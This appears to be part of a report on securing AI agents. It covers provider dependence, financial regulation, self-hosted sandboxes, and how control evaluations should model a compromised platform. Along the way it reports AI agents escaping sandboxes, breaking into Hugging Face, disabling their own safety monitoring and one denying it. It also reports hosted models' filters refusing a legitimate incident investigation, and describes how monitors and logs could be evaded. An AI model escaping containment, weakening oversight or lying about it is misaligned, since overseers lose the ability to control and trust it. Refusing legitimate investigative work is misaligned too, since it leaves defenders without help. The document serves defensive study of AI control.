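In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of the direct access to its Claude models that it had given Windsurf, which makes software for programmers. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI. This was an ordinary commercial decision, and no security measure failed. But a company whose monitor depended on that access would have had a few days to replace part of its trusted computing base.

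Conflicts of this kind are likely to recur because Amazon, Google and Microsoft are both suppliers to Anthropic and its competitors, according to its prospectus. Money may also affect how readily a provider stops a service that seems unsafe. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports commitments of at least $475 billion for cloud computing, much of which Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. A company in that position loses a great deal by shutting down a popular product on suspicion. But it would also lose customers quickly after a serious breach, so it has a financial reason to take security seriously.

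### What financial regulators oversee

Regulators have begun to treat dependence on a few technology companies as a risk in itself, mainly in finance. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to banks, insurers, investment firms and others. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains that any outside company that supplies them with cloud computing, software or data analysis counts as a third-party provider. But EU authorities directly oversee only the providers they have named as critical.

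The European Supervisory Authorities named the first critical ICT third-party providers on 18 November 2025, after collecting data from the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts (ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). According to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*, they designated 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. None is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

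The list left out Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites. Cloudflare had a worldwide outage on the day the authorities published the list. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) observed that some missing providers arguably met the criteria. It also suggested that authorities may be able to reach a designated company's suppliers by examining how the company manages its subcontractors. An AI developer whose models banks use through AWS might come under some scrutiny this way.

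The UK's scheme is similar but has so far covered fewer companies. The Treasury's first designations were AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, and three regulators began overseeing them on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The regulators can require tests of how a provider would cope with a given disaster, reports at each stage of an incident, self-assessments and reviews by outside experts, as Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* describes. In January, a parliamentary committee had recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI providers as well as the cloud companies by the end of 2026, Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* reports.

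These rules cover AI safeguards only indirectly. The UK regulators oversee only the resilience of the services that the four companies provide to British financial firms. If a bank's agents and policy engine run on AWS, an outage that stops the policy engine is the kind of event the scheme is meant to address. The bank is still responsible for whether the engine's rules are sensible and whether a content filter misses half of what it should catch, because the UK regulators and DORA both leave firms to manage their own suppliers. An AI developer that tests a dangerous model on its own network isn't a financial firm, so OpenAI's research environment in July would have been outside both schemes, even though it had several of the weaknesses they address, such as too much dependence on a single service.

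The incident reports could still help people who run agents, because UK-designated providers must inform affected firms as well as regulators. These rules don't give firms outside finance an equivalent right to be informed.

### The case for large providers

The strongest reason to rely on a large provider is that even skilled organisations and people can leave known flaws unfixed on machines they maintain themselves. OpenAI, which has excellent engineers, left the host of its package service exposed to a kernel flaw that was already public. Dinaburg, a professional security researcher, was running a library that lacked fixes its developers had already made. A cloud company that updates all its hosts centrally does this work for every customer, including those who would have forgotten to do it.

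A large provider can also keep specialists on duty at all hours. The intruders at Hugging Face spread through several clusters over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. AWS took in $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and can spread the cost of round-the-clock staff across a very large number of customers. It can also pay for work that almost no customer would attempt alone, such as checking a new access-control engine against 10¹⁵ samples from live traffic. Few customers could design their own microVM or buy spare hardware in several countries.

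AWS's record on disclosure is mixed. It has committed to publishing a summary of the causes and remedies of every outage that affects customers widely, and to keeping each summary available for at least five years. Many organisations that host their own systems publish nothing. But the criteria for a summary cover events such as failed commands, loss of power and damage to a large part of a service, so a breach in which an intruder quietly read one customer's data wouldn't meet them.

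An individual customer and the public can reasonably reach different conclusions about concentration. Suppose, for illustration, that a thousand companies each have a 5% chance of a serious breach in a year if they run their own machines, and that one provider has a 0.5% chance of a breach that exposes them all. Each company is ten times safer with the provider, and the expected number of companies breached per year falls from 50 to 5. But with the provider, most years have no breach, and about one year in 200 exposes all thousand companies together. Regulators worry about their being exposed together, though any one customer has little reason to.

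### Hosted, rented and owned

Self-hosting more of an agent's system replaces one set of trusted parts with another. The table compares the hosted agent with an organisation running everything itself, then compares each later arrangement with the one above it.

| Arrangement | Removes | Keeps | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted agent | The customer's own servers and the people who would maintain them | The customer's accounts, rules and approvals | The provider's model, scaffold, sandbox, logs and staff, and the barriers between its customers |
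| Agent on rented machines, with a model reached over the internet | The provider's scaffold and sandbox | The model's developer, and a cloud company's hypervisor, firmware, chips and administrators | The customer's own scaffold, sandbox, proxy and updates |
| Agent and open-weight model on owned machines | The cloud company, its other customers and the company that serves the model | Makers of chips, firmware and operating systems, sources of packages, and whoever trained the model | The customer's building, technicians and spare parts, and the software that runs the model |

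Rented machines leave a good deal with providers, as one product shows in detail. Anthropic now lets customers of Claude Managed Agents run the sandbox themselves, on machines they own or rent. Under the arrangement in Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, the agent works like this:

1. The customer creates a session, and Anthropic places it in a queue.
2. A program called a worker, running on the customer's machine, collects the session from the queue.
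3. Claude runs on Anthropic's side and asks for a command, for example to read a file.
4. The worker runs the command on the customer's machine and sends the result back to Anthropic.

The customer's files stay where they are until the agent reads them, and the customer controls what the sandbox can connect to. But Anthropic still receives everything the agent's commands return, and it stores the agent's long-term memory and the session's transcript. This arrangement therefore can't keep a file secret from Anthropic once the agent reads it.

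The arrangement also creates a new dependence on Anthropic's security. The worker carries out requests from Anthropic's side, so an intruder there could in principle send commands to the customer's machine. A firewall that blocks incoming connections wouldn't prevent this, because the worker fetches its work over an outgoing connection. The customer's sandbox therefore has to protect against the provider as well as the agent.

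Agents often reach outside tools through MCP, a standard way of connecting models to other software, and Anthropic's service can contact these tools without going through the customer's sandbox. A customer could therefore block all internet traffic from the sandbox and still leave a second way out, like the browsing tool on the scaffold server in Redwood Research's design. Anthropic documents how to close this gap by having the worker provide the tools. It also offers a version of Managed Agents that the customer runs entirely.

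A customer who self-hosts must also protect credentials. Anthropic warns customers to keep their main access key off the worker's machine, because the agent's commands could read it there. With the hosted version, the customer has no such machine to secure.

Owning the hardware is the only complete protection against a cloud administrator with physical access, because it removes the cloud company entirely. But the owner's technicians then have that access, and the owner has to notice when the firmware needs updating. The owner also still depends on outside software. OpenAI hosted its own package service, which kept the cloud's package tools out of the trusted computing base, but the service still relied on JFrog's code, and OpenAI added a shared credential, its own configuration and delays in updating. The service failed because of both the vendor's flaws and OpenAI's choices.

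Self-hosting does not make a model trustworthy either. A subverted model of the kind IAPS describes would behave the same way on the customer's own hardware as in a provider's data centre. The customer could at least keep the copy it had tested, without the provider replacing it.

### Hugging Face's investigation and the open-weight gap

When Hugging Face began analysing the intruders' activity in July, it sent the material to leading models hosted by other companies. The requests contained large amounts of real attack data, and the companies' safety filters blocked them because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. During that analysis, none of the attackers' data, or the credentials it mentioned,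 left Hugging Face's systems.

The company recommends that other organisations choose and vet a model they can run themselves before they need it. The company doesn't regard the episode as an argument against safety filters on hosted models, and has told the providers what happened.

A local model had another advantage, though nobody could have known it that week. The intruders were OpenAI's agents, so if Hugging Face had relied on an OpenAI service, OpenAI would have supplied the model used to investigate its own agents and received the evidence. Wijk and colleagues knowingly faced this problem when they used an OpenAI model to study the same incident.

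Running the model locally meant trusting whoever trained it, as well as a platform that intruders had just broken into. Hugging Face had rebuilt the machines it knew were compromised. An organisation that follows its advice should still keep the investigating model on a separate system with its own administrators, because intruders who control the machine running the model could alter its inputs or outputs.

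Running a model locally usually means giving up some capability, because the strongest models generally can't be downloaded. Whether that matters depends on the job. Hugging Face showed that sorting through records of a past attack doesn't require the strongest model.

Using a weaker model is a more serious problem for a monitor, which has to detect a newer agent's attacks as they happen. Results on SandboxEscapeBench improved greatly in about two months, although the testers had also raised the budget. Even a slightly older monitor could therefore miss attacks that it would never have generated itself. Using an open-weight model as the agent too reduces the problem, but leaves the organisation with a less capable agent.

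A weaker local monitor can still be useful alongside a stronger hosted one. If both have to approve a risky action, a subverted or misled hosted monitor can't approve it alone.

### Whether a second provider helps

Anthropic's arrangements show why the answer depends on the policy. It has secured 5 gigawatts of computing power from Google and up to 5 from Amazon, according to Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026). If Amazon's data centres fail, Claude can keep running on Google's, so the second provider makes an interruption less likely. Serving Claude from both, however, means storing the model's weights with both, so Anthropic has to trust one more organisation to keep them secret. Unless confidential computing protects the weights from the operators, an intruder who breaks into either company could steal them.

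Using a second provider for an agent's safeguards reduces risk when harm requires both providers to fail, and increases it when either one's failure is enough. Copying every log entry to another company as it is written makes the record much harder to falsify, because an intruder would have to alter both copies. But two companies then hold any confidential data in the log.

When an agent is split between companies, the policy being enforced determines whether the customer has to trust one of them or both. Cloudflare's *Set up Claude Managed Agents* describes an agent whose scaffold runs at Anthropic while its sandbox and network controls run at Cloudflare. If all the agent's traffic goes through Cloudflare, a rule against contacting unapproved sites would hold even if Anthropic's systems were completely compromised. But the customer has to trust both companies to enforce a rule that nobody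 else may see its files, because files in Cloudflare's sandbox become text in Anthropic's transcript.

Availability also becomes harder to maintain. Suppose the agent's provider and the monitor's provider each have one outage a year, on different days, as long as AWS's outage of about 14 and a half hours in October 2025. If the agent stops whenever either provider is down, it loses about 29 hours a year instead of 14 and a half. If it keeps running without the monitor, it loses about 14 and a half hours but runs unsupervised for another 14 and a half.

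Even where both providers must fail before containment does, using two doesn't rule out common-cause failures. A customer might rent its sandbox from AWS and buy its monitor from Anthropic, but the monitor might also run on AWS. If the customer uses Claude through Amazon for the agent and through Google for the monitor, both depend on the same weights. One stolen laptop may also hold an administrator's passwords for both accounts.

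Customers can check their own passwords and models, but they can't easily check which companies depend on one another. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with what its suppliers, investors and hosts had filed with the US financial regulator that year. Both sides named only four of the 18 relationships. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, but the prospectus doesn't mention Akamai. A customer who read the prospectus could have moved its backup safeguards to Akamai in the mistaken belief that the two companies were unconnected. Companies that sell safeguards could fix this fairly cheaply by telling customers which clouds, models and identity services each product depends on, and notifying them when the list changes.

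## How control evaluations should treat a compromised platform

A list of dependencies shows which companies a customer's safeguards rely on, but not how much those companies add to the risk of running an agent. A control evaluation can easily omit this risk too. Testers treat the agent as hostile but often trust the platform to confine it in the sandbox, send its every action to the monitor, and keep an accurate log. If 0.1% of test runs end in harm, that is the rate for a hostile agent on a platform that works as assumed.

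A control evaluation can't test the assumption that the platform works, because the platform's chance of failing doesn't affect the results unless it actually fails. For example, the *Kairos* benchmark ran without a microVM, so vulnerabilities in the microVM could not have changed the result. An evaluator therefore has to state the assumption next to the result and look for separate evidence for it.

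### Adding up the risk

Over a given period, the platform may stay intact, somebody may take over the proxy, or the agent may gain control of the host. If the evaluator's list of states covers every possibility without overlap, the total risk is

P(harm) = Σₛ P(s) × P(harm | s)

where P(s) is the chance that the platform is in state s, and P(harm | s) is the chance of harm in that state. A control evaluation on an intact platform measures P(harm | intact) and nothing else. Every probability has to cover the same thing, such as one year of one deployment. They also all assume a hostile agent, so the total isn't a forecast of how often real agents will do harm.

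The agent, an outside intruder or a mistake may compromise the platform. A control evaluation should count the compromise if it makes harm by the agent more likely. If an intruder steals customers' data and the agent plays no part, the loss belongs in a different calculation.

### Illustration: a 2% chance of compromise

Suppose that harm has a 0.1% chance over a year on an intact platform and a 50% chance on a compromised one, and that the platform has a 2% chance of compromise. All three figures are invented. The total is

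0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 50% = 0.098% + 1% ≈ 1.1%

This total is eleven times the evaluated figure, and 91% of it comes from the compromised platform, which the evaluation didn't cover. A monitor that prevented all harm on the intact platform would reduce the total only to 1%, while halving the chance of compromise would reduce it to 0.6%.

The table keeps 0.1% for the intact platform and varies the other two figures.

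| Chance of compromise | Total if harm then has a 10% chance | Total if 50% | Total if 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.10% | 0.11% | 0.12% |
| 0.2% | 0.12% | 0.20% | 0.30% |
| 2% | 0.30% | 1.10% | 2.10% |
| 10% | 1.09% | 5.09% | 10.09% |

If a compromise has a 50% chance of leading to harm, the evaluated risk is close to the total risk only when the chance of compromise is about one in 5,000 or less. At one in 500, the total risk is double the evaluated risk.

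### Why the inputs are hard to estimate

A clean record is weak evidence unless it is very long. To be 95% confident that the chance of compromise is below 2% a year, an operator would need about 150 years of experience across comparable platforms with no known compromise, or about 300 years if operators notice only half of all compromises. Platforms don't stay comparable for nearly that long. OpenAI changed its research environment several times between July and October 2026, and each change made the earlier record less relevant.

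The chance of compromise also depends on the agent. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, agents weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and one later denied it. Unlike a disk's failure rate, an estimate such as a 2% chance of compromise per year applies only to a platform that holds a particular agent, and a new model can make the estimate obsolete. In the Redwood Research essay on agents that write infrastructure, Shlegeris considers the security of Amazon's cloud pretty good but doubts that it would withstand vastly superhuman AIs that put hundreds of thousands of human-equivalent years into attacking it.

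Harm after a compromise is also hard to measure, because it depends on which part failed and for how long. A monitor's accuracy on an intact platform may not hold on a compromised one. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that any guarantee from training a model is conditional and statistical, and that its probability varies with the inputs and context. Testers who measure a monitor only on true records therefore learn little about how it performs when a compromised sandbox sends it false ones.

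### What an evaluator can bound

Rough upper limits are often enough for a decision. Even if a compromised platform always led to harm, the total chance of harm couldn't exceed the evaluated figure plus the chance of compromise, or 2.1% in the illustration. The chance of compromise can't exceed the sum of the parts' chances of failing, as with the eight parts in the earlier illustration.

An evaluator can also avoid inventing a probability of compromise by starting from the largest acceptable risk, L, and calculating the highest tolerable chance of compromise. If h is the chance of harm on the intact platform and c the chance on the compromised one, that limit is (L − h) / (c − h). With L at 0.5%, the figures above give (0.5 − 0.1) / (50 − 0.1), or about 0.8%. The evaluator can then ask the people who run the platform whether their evidence supports a figure that low. If they can't show that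 it does, the case for running the agent is incomplete.

A successful break-in puts a lower limit on the estimated chance of compromise. After OpenAI's models escaped from hardened virtual machines in its tests, nobody could have defended a low estimate for an equally capable hostile agent until the company closed the escape routes. Where the evidence supports only a wide range, the evaluator should report that range rather than a single figure.

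### Leaving compromise out and saying so

The easiest option is to explicitly exclude platform compromise from the evaluation. This is sensible when testers want to compare two monitors on the same platform, and it may be the only option for outside researchers who can't inspect the platform. *Kairos* does this well by listing what has to hold and what is out of scope.

The exclusion is a problem when somebody uses the figure to decide whether to run an agent. In the illustration, they would leave out nine-tenths of the risk. Listing the exclusion among the assumptions won't prevent this, because people repeat the main figure without it. It would be safer to state the condition wherever the figure appears, for example as "0.1% if the sandbox, proxy, kernel and log store are intact, which we did not test".

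Testers should also describe how the test platform differs from the real one. A result from one agent on one laptop is poor evidence about a cluster where hundreds of agents share a package service.

### Assuming that a named part has failed

An assumed-failure test sets aside the question of how likely a part is to fail and measures what happens if it does. The testers give the agent the result of a break-in, so nobody has to find a way in. Suppose they want to know how much depends on the proxy:

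1. They define the failure. The proxy might stop, forward everything or take orders from the agent, and each would do different damage.
2. They put the proxy into that condition on a copy of the platform that holds no real data and has no real connection to the outside.
3. They run the same agent on the same tasks as in the original evaluation and count the harmful outcomes.
4. They record which safeguard noticed, how long it took, and when the agent's actions stopped having effects.

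If harm rises only from 0.1% to 0.2%, other safeguards are backing the proxy up. If it rises to 50%, nothing much is.

The results also let an evaluator divide the compromised state into several. Keep the 2% chance of compromise, but suppose it consists of a 1% chance that the monitor stops, a 0.5% chance that the proxy forwards everything and a 0.5% chance that the agent controls the host kernel. If tests put the chance of harm at 2%, 5% and 50% respectively, the total is

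0.098% + 0.02% + 0.025% + 0.25% ≈ 0.39%

This is about a third of the earlier total, because most of the failures now do limited damage. Nearly two-thirds of what remains comes from the kernel.

This method could test OpenAI's principle that no single compromise should provide a path to the internet. Testers would give the agent control of each service in turn and see whether it reaches the internet. If they had tested the package service this way before July, containment would have failed immediately, and they wouldn't have needed to know about the flaws that the agents later used.

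Tests that disable one part at a time miss common-cause failures, in which a single cause disables several parts. Testers can't try every combination, since the 15 parts in the table at the start of this reference make 105 pairs alone. They can instead group parts by what they share and disable each group at once, such as everything on one host, everything one administrator account can change, or everything that relies on the same model. That might take half a dozen tests and would cover the combinations most likely to occur.

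The method is least useful for the lowest layers. If testers assume that the agent controls the chip, they have no safeguards left to measure on that machine. The test only confirms that everything there depends on the chip, which they already knew. They still need evidence about how likely the chip is to fail.

### Joining separate tests in a safety case

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In a safety case, each input to the formula becomes a claim with its own evidence. The control evaluation supports the claim that harm is rare on an intact platform. Isolation tests, patching records, attestation and proofs are evidence about the chance of compromise, and assumed-failure tests and practice drills show how much harm would follow. Specialists can work on the claims they know best, and this is the only approach here that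 can estimate the total risk.

The argument is most likely to fail where it combines evidence from the control team and the security team. The two teams may have tested different versions of the sandbox. The people who attacked the platform may have used a weaker model than the one in the control evaluation. Each team may also assume that the other has examined a shared service. Every piece of evidence therefore needs a date, the version tested and a description of the attacker, and one person should be responsible for the whole argument.

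Outsiders can check a company's argument by attacking its safeguards and comparing the results with its public claims. METR (2026) reports that one of its staff spent three weeks doing this with some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. The exercise revealed several new vulnerabilities, none of which severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. That conclusion is more useful than a count of vulnerabilities because it connects each flaw to the claims that depend on the flawed part, though it rests on one person's work on part of the system.

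### Treating the provider as a possible adversary

For some policies, an evaluator should also ask what would happen if a provider worked against the customer, whether through a breach, a legal order or a conflict of interest. An outage can have some of the same effects without anyone intending harm.

A customer can simulate parts of a platform compromise. It can cut off the company that supplies its monitor and see whether the agent stops, or replace the monitor's verdicts with approvals and see whether another safeguard detects the change. It can also compare the provider's log with a copy kept elsewhere. But it can't test whether a cloud company's staff could read its machines' memory. For that it has to rely on evidence about the design, mainly attestation, which doesn't cover an insider with physical access.

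If one company supplies the model, the sandbox, the policy engine and the logs, nearly every policy will fail, so the evaluation will be short. The result is still worth reporting to a customer who had counted these as four separate safeguards.

An AI company that runs its own agents on its own machines is its own provider. Shlegeris regards Google as better placed than Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI because it has famously good security and doesn't rely on outside cloud providers. Owning everything shortens the list of companies to trust, but then no other company has records that could contradict Google's.

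Whether this assumption is worth the effort depends on who will use the result. A small firm whose agent sorts invoices could do little with it. But an evaluation meant to reassure the public about an AI company can't assume that the company is honest, because people who already trust the company don't need the reassurance.

### What each evaluation should report

Whichever approach they choose, evaluators should report the trusted parts, their owners, the evidence for trusting them, their shared dependencies, and the time it takes to detect a failure and halt the agent. The details of each will depend on the approach.

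| Approach | Trusted parts and owners | Evidence | Shared dependencies | Time to detect and halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude compromise | Every part assumed intact, with its version and owner | What the owners have published, or "none" | Any that the real platform has and the test platform lacks | Measured on an intact platform only |
| Assume a failure | The failed part, its owner and how it failed, plus the parts that still had to work | Chance of harm with the part working and with it failed | Everything else the same fault would disable | From the failure to the alert, then to the end of the agent's effects |
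| Join tests in a safety case | The parts behind each claim, and who answers for it | Results with dates, versions and the attacker's strength | Parts on which more than one claim relies | The slowest result from drills and real incidents |
| Treat the provider as an adversary | Everything the provider runs or can change | Attestation, outside audits, records kept elsewhere | Clouds, models and owners common to the agent and its safeguards | Whether the customer can notice and stop the agent without the provider |

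Evaluators should measure the time to halt until the agent's actions stop having effects. Cutting off the model's output prevents new commands, but a program the agent has already started may keep running on another machine.

An entry for one component can be short. A hypothetical entry for a proxy might state that the platform team runs it, that it shares a host with the log writer, and that an outside company tested the current version in October and found two vulnerabilities, both now fixed. It might add that when testers disabled the proxy's rules, the monitor raised an alert after 12 minutes and staff stopped the agent 20 minutes later. This would show readers that one kernel flaw could threaten both the network boundary and the logs, and that an agent could be online for about half an hour before staff stopped it.

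### Agents as insiders at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind published a plan in June 2026 for controlling the agents it uses internally. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) compares an untrusted agent to a rogue employee who already has access to the office. The plan breaks possible attacks into smaller steps, following MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how real attackers behave. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on the safety and alignment of advanced AI, told Fortune (2026) that the plan borrows a lot from security.

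Thinking about the platform can start with how a company plans for a rogue employee. The company has to consider which doors the employee can open and whether they could tamper with the cameras.

The plan builds on traditional safeguards such as sandboxing and endpoint security. Alignment is the primary defence, and a further layer of monitoring and blocking assumes that alignment may have failed. In this report's terms, the results from that further layer are conditional on the traditional safeguards working.

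DeepMind measures its control system by coverage (the share of traffic it monitors), recall (the share of misaligned behaviour it catches) and time to response. All three depend on the platform, coverage most obviously, because the platform counts the total traffic. Suppose coverage is 99% and recall is 95%, so the system catches about 94% of bad behaviour. If a compromised part of the platform keeps a tenth of the traffic out of the count, the company will still report 99% coverage, but the system will catch only about 85% of bad behaviour. It may well do worse, because the bad behaviour is likely to be in the uncounted tenth. An independent count, for instance from the chips' own usage records, would be a useful check.

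The planned response depends on how much harm an action could do. Reviewers can check low-risk, reversible actions afterwards, but the system should block high-risk actions before they happen. It should also block actions that could weaken the platform, even when their immediate effect is small, because they may disable the later review.

When DeepMind analysed a million tasks carried out by coding agents, most of the events its monitoring flagged came from agents that had misunderstood an instruction or were too eager to finish the job. An overeager agent can damage a safeguard too, so a company that is confident its agents aren't hostile still needs to estimate the chance that its platform is compromised.

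### OpenAI's measures of November 2026

OpenAI's November document divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, and relies on different safeguards at each stage. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI depends mainly on isolation and monitoring during research because it can't yet count on alignment alone to prevent harm. When employees start using a model in their work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on alignment, filters and monitoring. A safety review must assess both the model and the safeguards before the model moves to the next stage.

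This review is necessary because a control result from the research stage applies only while the model stays in the sandbox. Evidence that a model did no harm in an offline environment can't justify letting it edit the code that runs the company's platform.

Running many agents can also undermine an evaluation's result. 日本時事新聞 says that OpenAI combined 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the motion of fluids. If an evaluation found one harmful outcome per 10,000 agents, a run of that size would produce one on average.

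OpenAI argued in September that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It accepts that full safety cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power will be hard to make because each new level of capability brings new complexity. That difficulty justifies wide ranges in estimates of a model's behaviour, but it is a weaker excuse for being vague about the platform, much of which is ordinary software that engineers have known how to test for decades.

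OpenAI's models now test the containment of its research environment continually. Frequent testing lowers the chance of compromise by shortening the time that a hole stays open. If changes to the platform opened one hole a month and every test found all open holes, the platform would have a hole about half the time with monthly tests and less than 2% of the time with daily tests.

Real tests miss some holes. These tests also work only if the models try their best and report what they find, but a control evaluation assumes that the same models may be hostile. OpenAI can therefore be much more confident in a hole it has confirmed than in a report that none exist. Human testers, or models from another developer, would make the negative results more convincing.

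OpenAI also watches for failures that the tests miss. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools. METR's October review, Rein and Kaufman's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), found gaps in what OpenAI's monitoring covered as of 21 July.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that the company built to stop a model once monitoring has raised an alarm. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how it works. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job to stop. The next time that job requests output from a model, the inference engine checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the engine caches recent permissions, and OpenAI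 is trying to eliminate the delay. If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the engine refuses all requests that depend on it until the service returns.

Control Room is thus "fail-secure" in Lampson and colleagues' sense. This reduces availability, since a fault in one system can stop all of OpenAI's frontier research. The halt doesn't require a stop function in each researcher's program, which removes a great deal of code from the trusted computing base. But it does rely on the inference engine to check permissions and on the monitoring system to detect problems. A safety case should therefore also cover what happens when the monitoring system stops reporting, which an assumed-failure test could establish in an afternoon.

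The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop, and recent experience suggests that the decision itself takes far longer. When a research model gained limited internet access on 20 September, the monitoring system detected it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the job for another two and a half hours. The detection met the target OpenAI had set in August of raising alerts within 30 minutes. OpenAI also expected staff to pause a job if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a serious alert, and the halt apparently came too late to meet that expectation.

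A faster switch would have made almost no difference that day. OpenAI's more important change is that its systems now stop a job automatically when they detect that a model has reached the internet. This will interrupt some harmless work, but it removes the slowest step. Evaluators should report the times for detection, decision and halt separately, because an agent could be free to act for much longer than the halt itself takes.

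### Whether this makes evaluations unbounded

Control researchers may object that the platform is the security team's job. They know about models and monitors, but kernels, firmware and cloud contracts need other skills. If every evaluation had to cover the platform, they might add, it would also have to cover the chip factory and physical access to the data centre, and could never be finished. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also supports dividing the work. It proposes that governments require model developers, hosting services, deploying organisations and users each to secure the systems they control.

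The objection is right that evaluators shouldn't check a hypervisor that specialists already check. But evaluators can state which parts a result depends on, ask the owners of those parts for evidence, and write "none" where the owners have none. This takes days of work at most. Dividing the work also creates gaps, because the failure of one team's shared service can undo another team's safeguards. Warnings can also get lost between teams, as they did at OpenAI before July.

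An evaluator can use the formula to decide which parts need no further analysis. If a part has at most a 0.01% chance of failing in the period, it can add no more than 0.01 percentage points to the total, even if harm is certain to follow. An evaluator with a limit of 0.5% can list that part and move on. The same applies to the cleaner with the key if the data centre's records support a low enough figure. If they don't, meeting the limit depends on the cleaner, and whoever approves the agent ought to know that.

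Limited resources are a better reason for small organisations than for AI companies to leave platform compromise out of a control evaluation. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. Half a dozen assumed-failure tests need few resources by comparison, but a firm with two engineers may still be unable to run them. Such a firm can state that its evaluation excludes compromise and ask its suppliers for their results.

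In return, assumed-failure tests would help security teams, who usually have more known flaws than time to fix them, by showing which parts would do the most damage if they failed. In the example of the monitor, the proxy and the kernel, a team that spent its month making the monitor more reliable could remove at most a twentieth of the total risk, while halving the chance that the agent takes over the kernel would remove almost a third.
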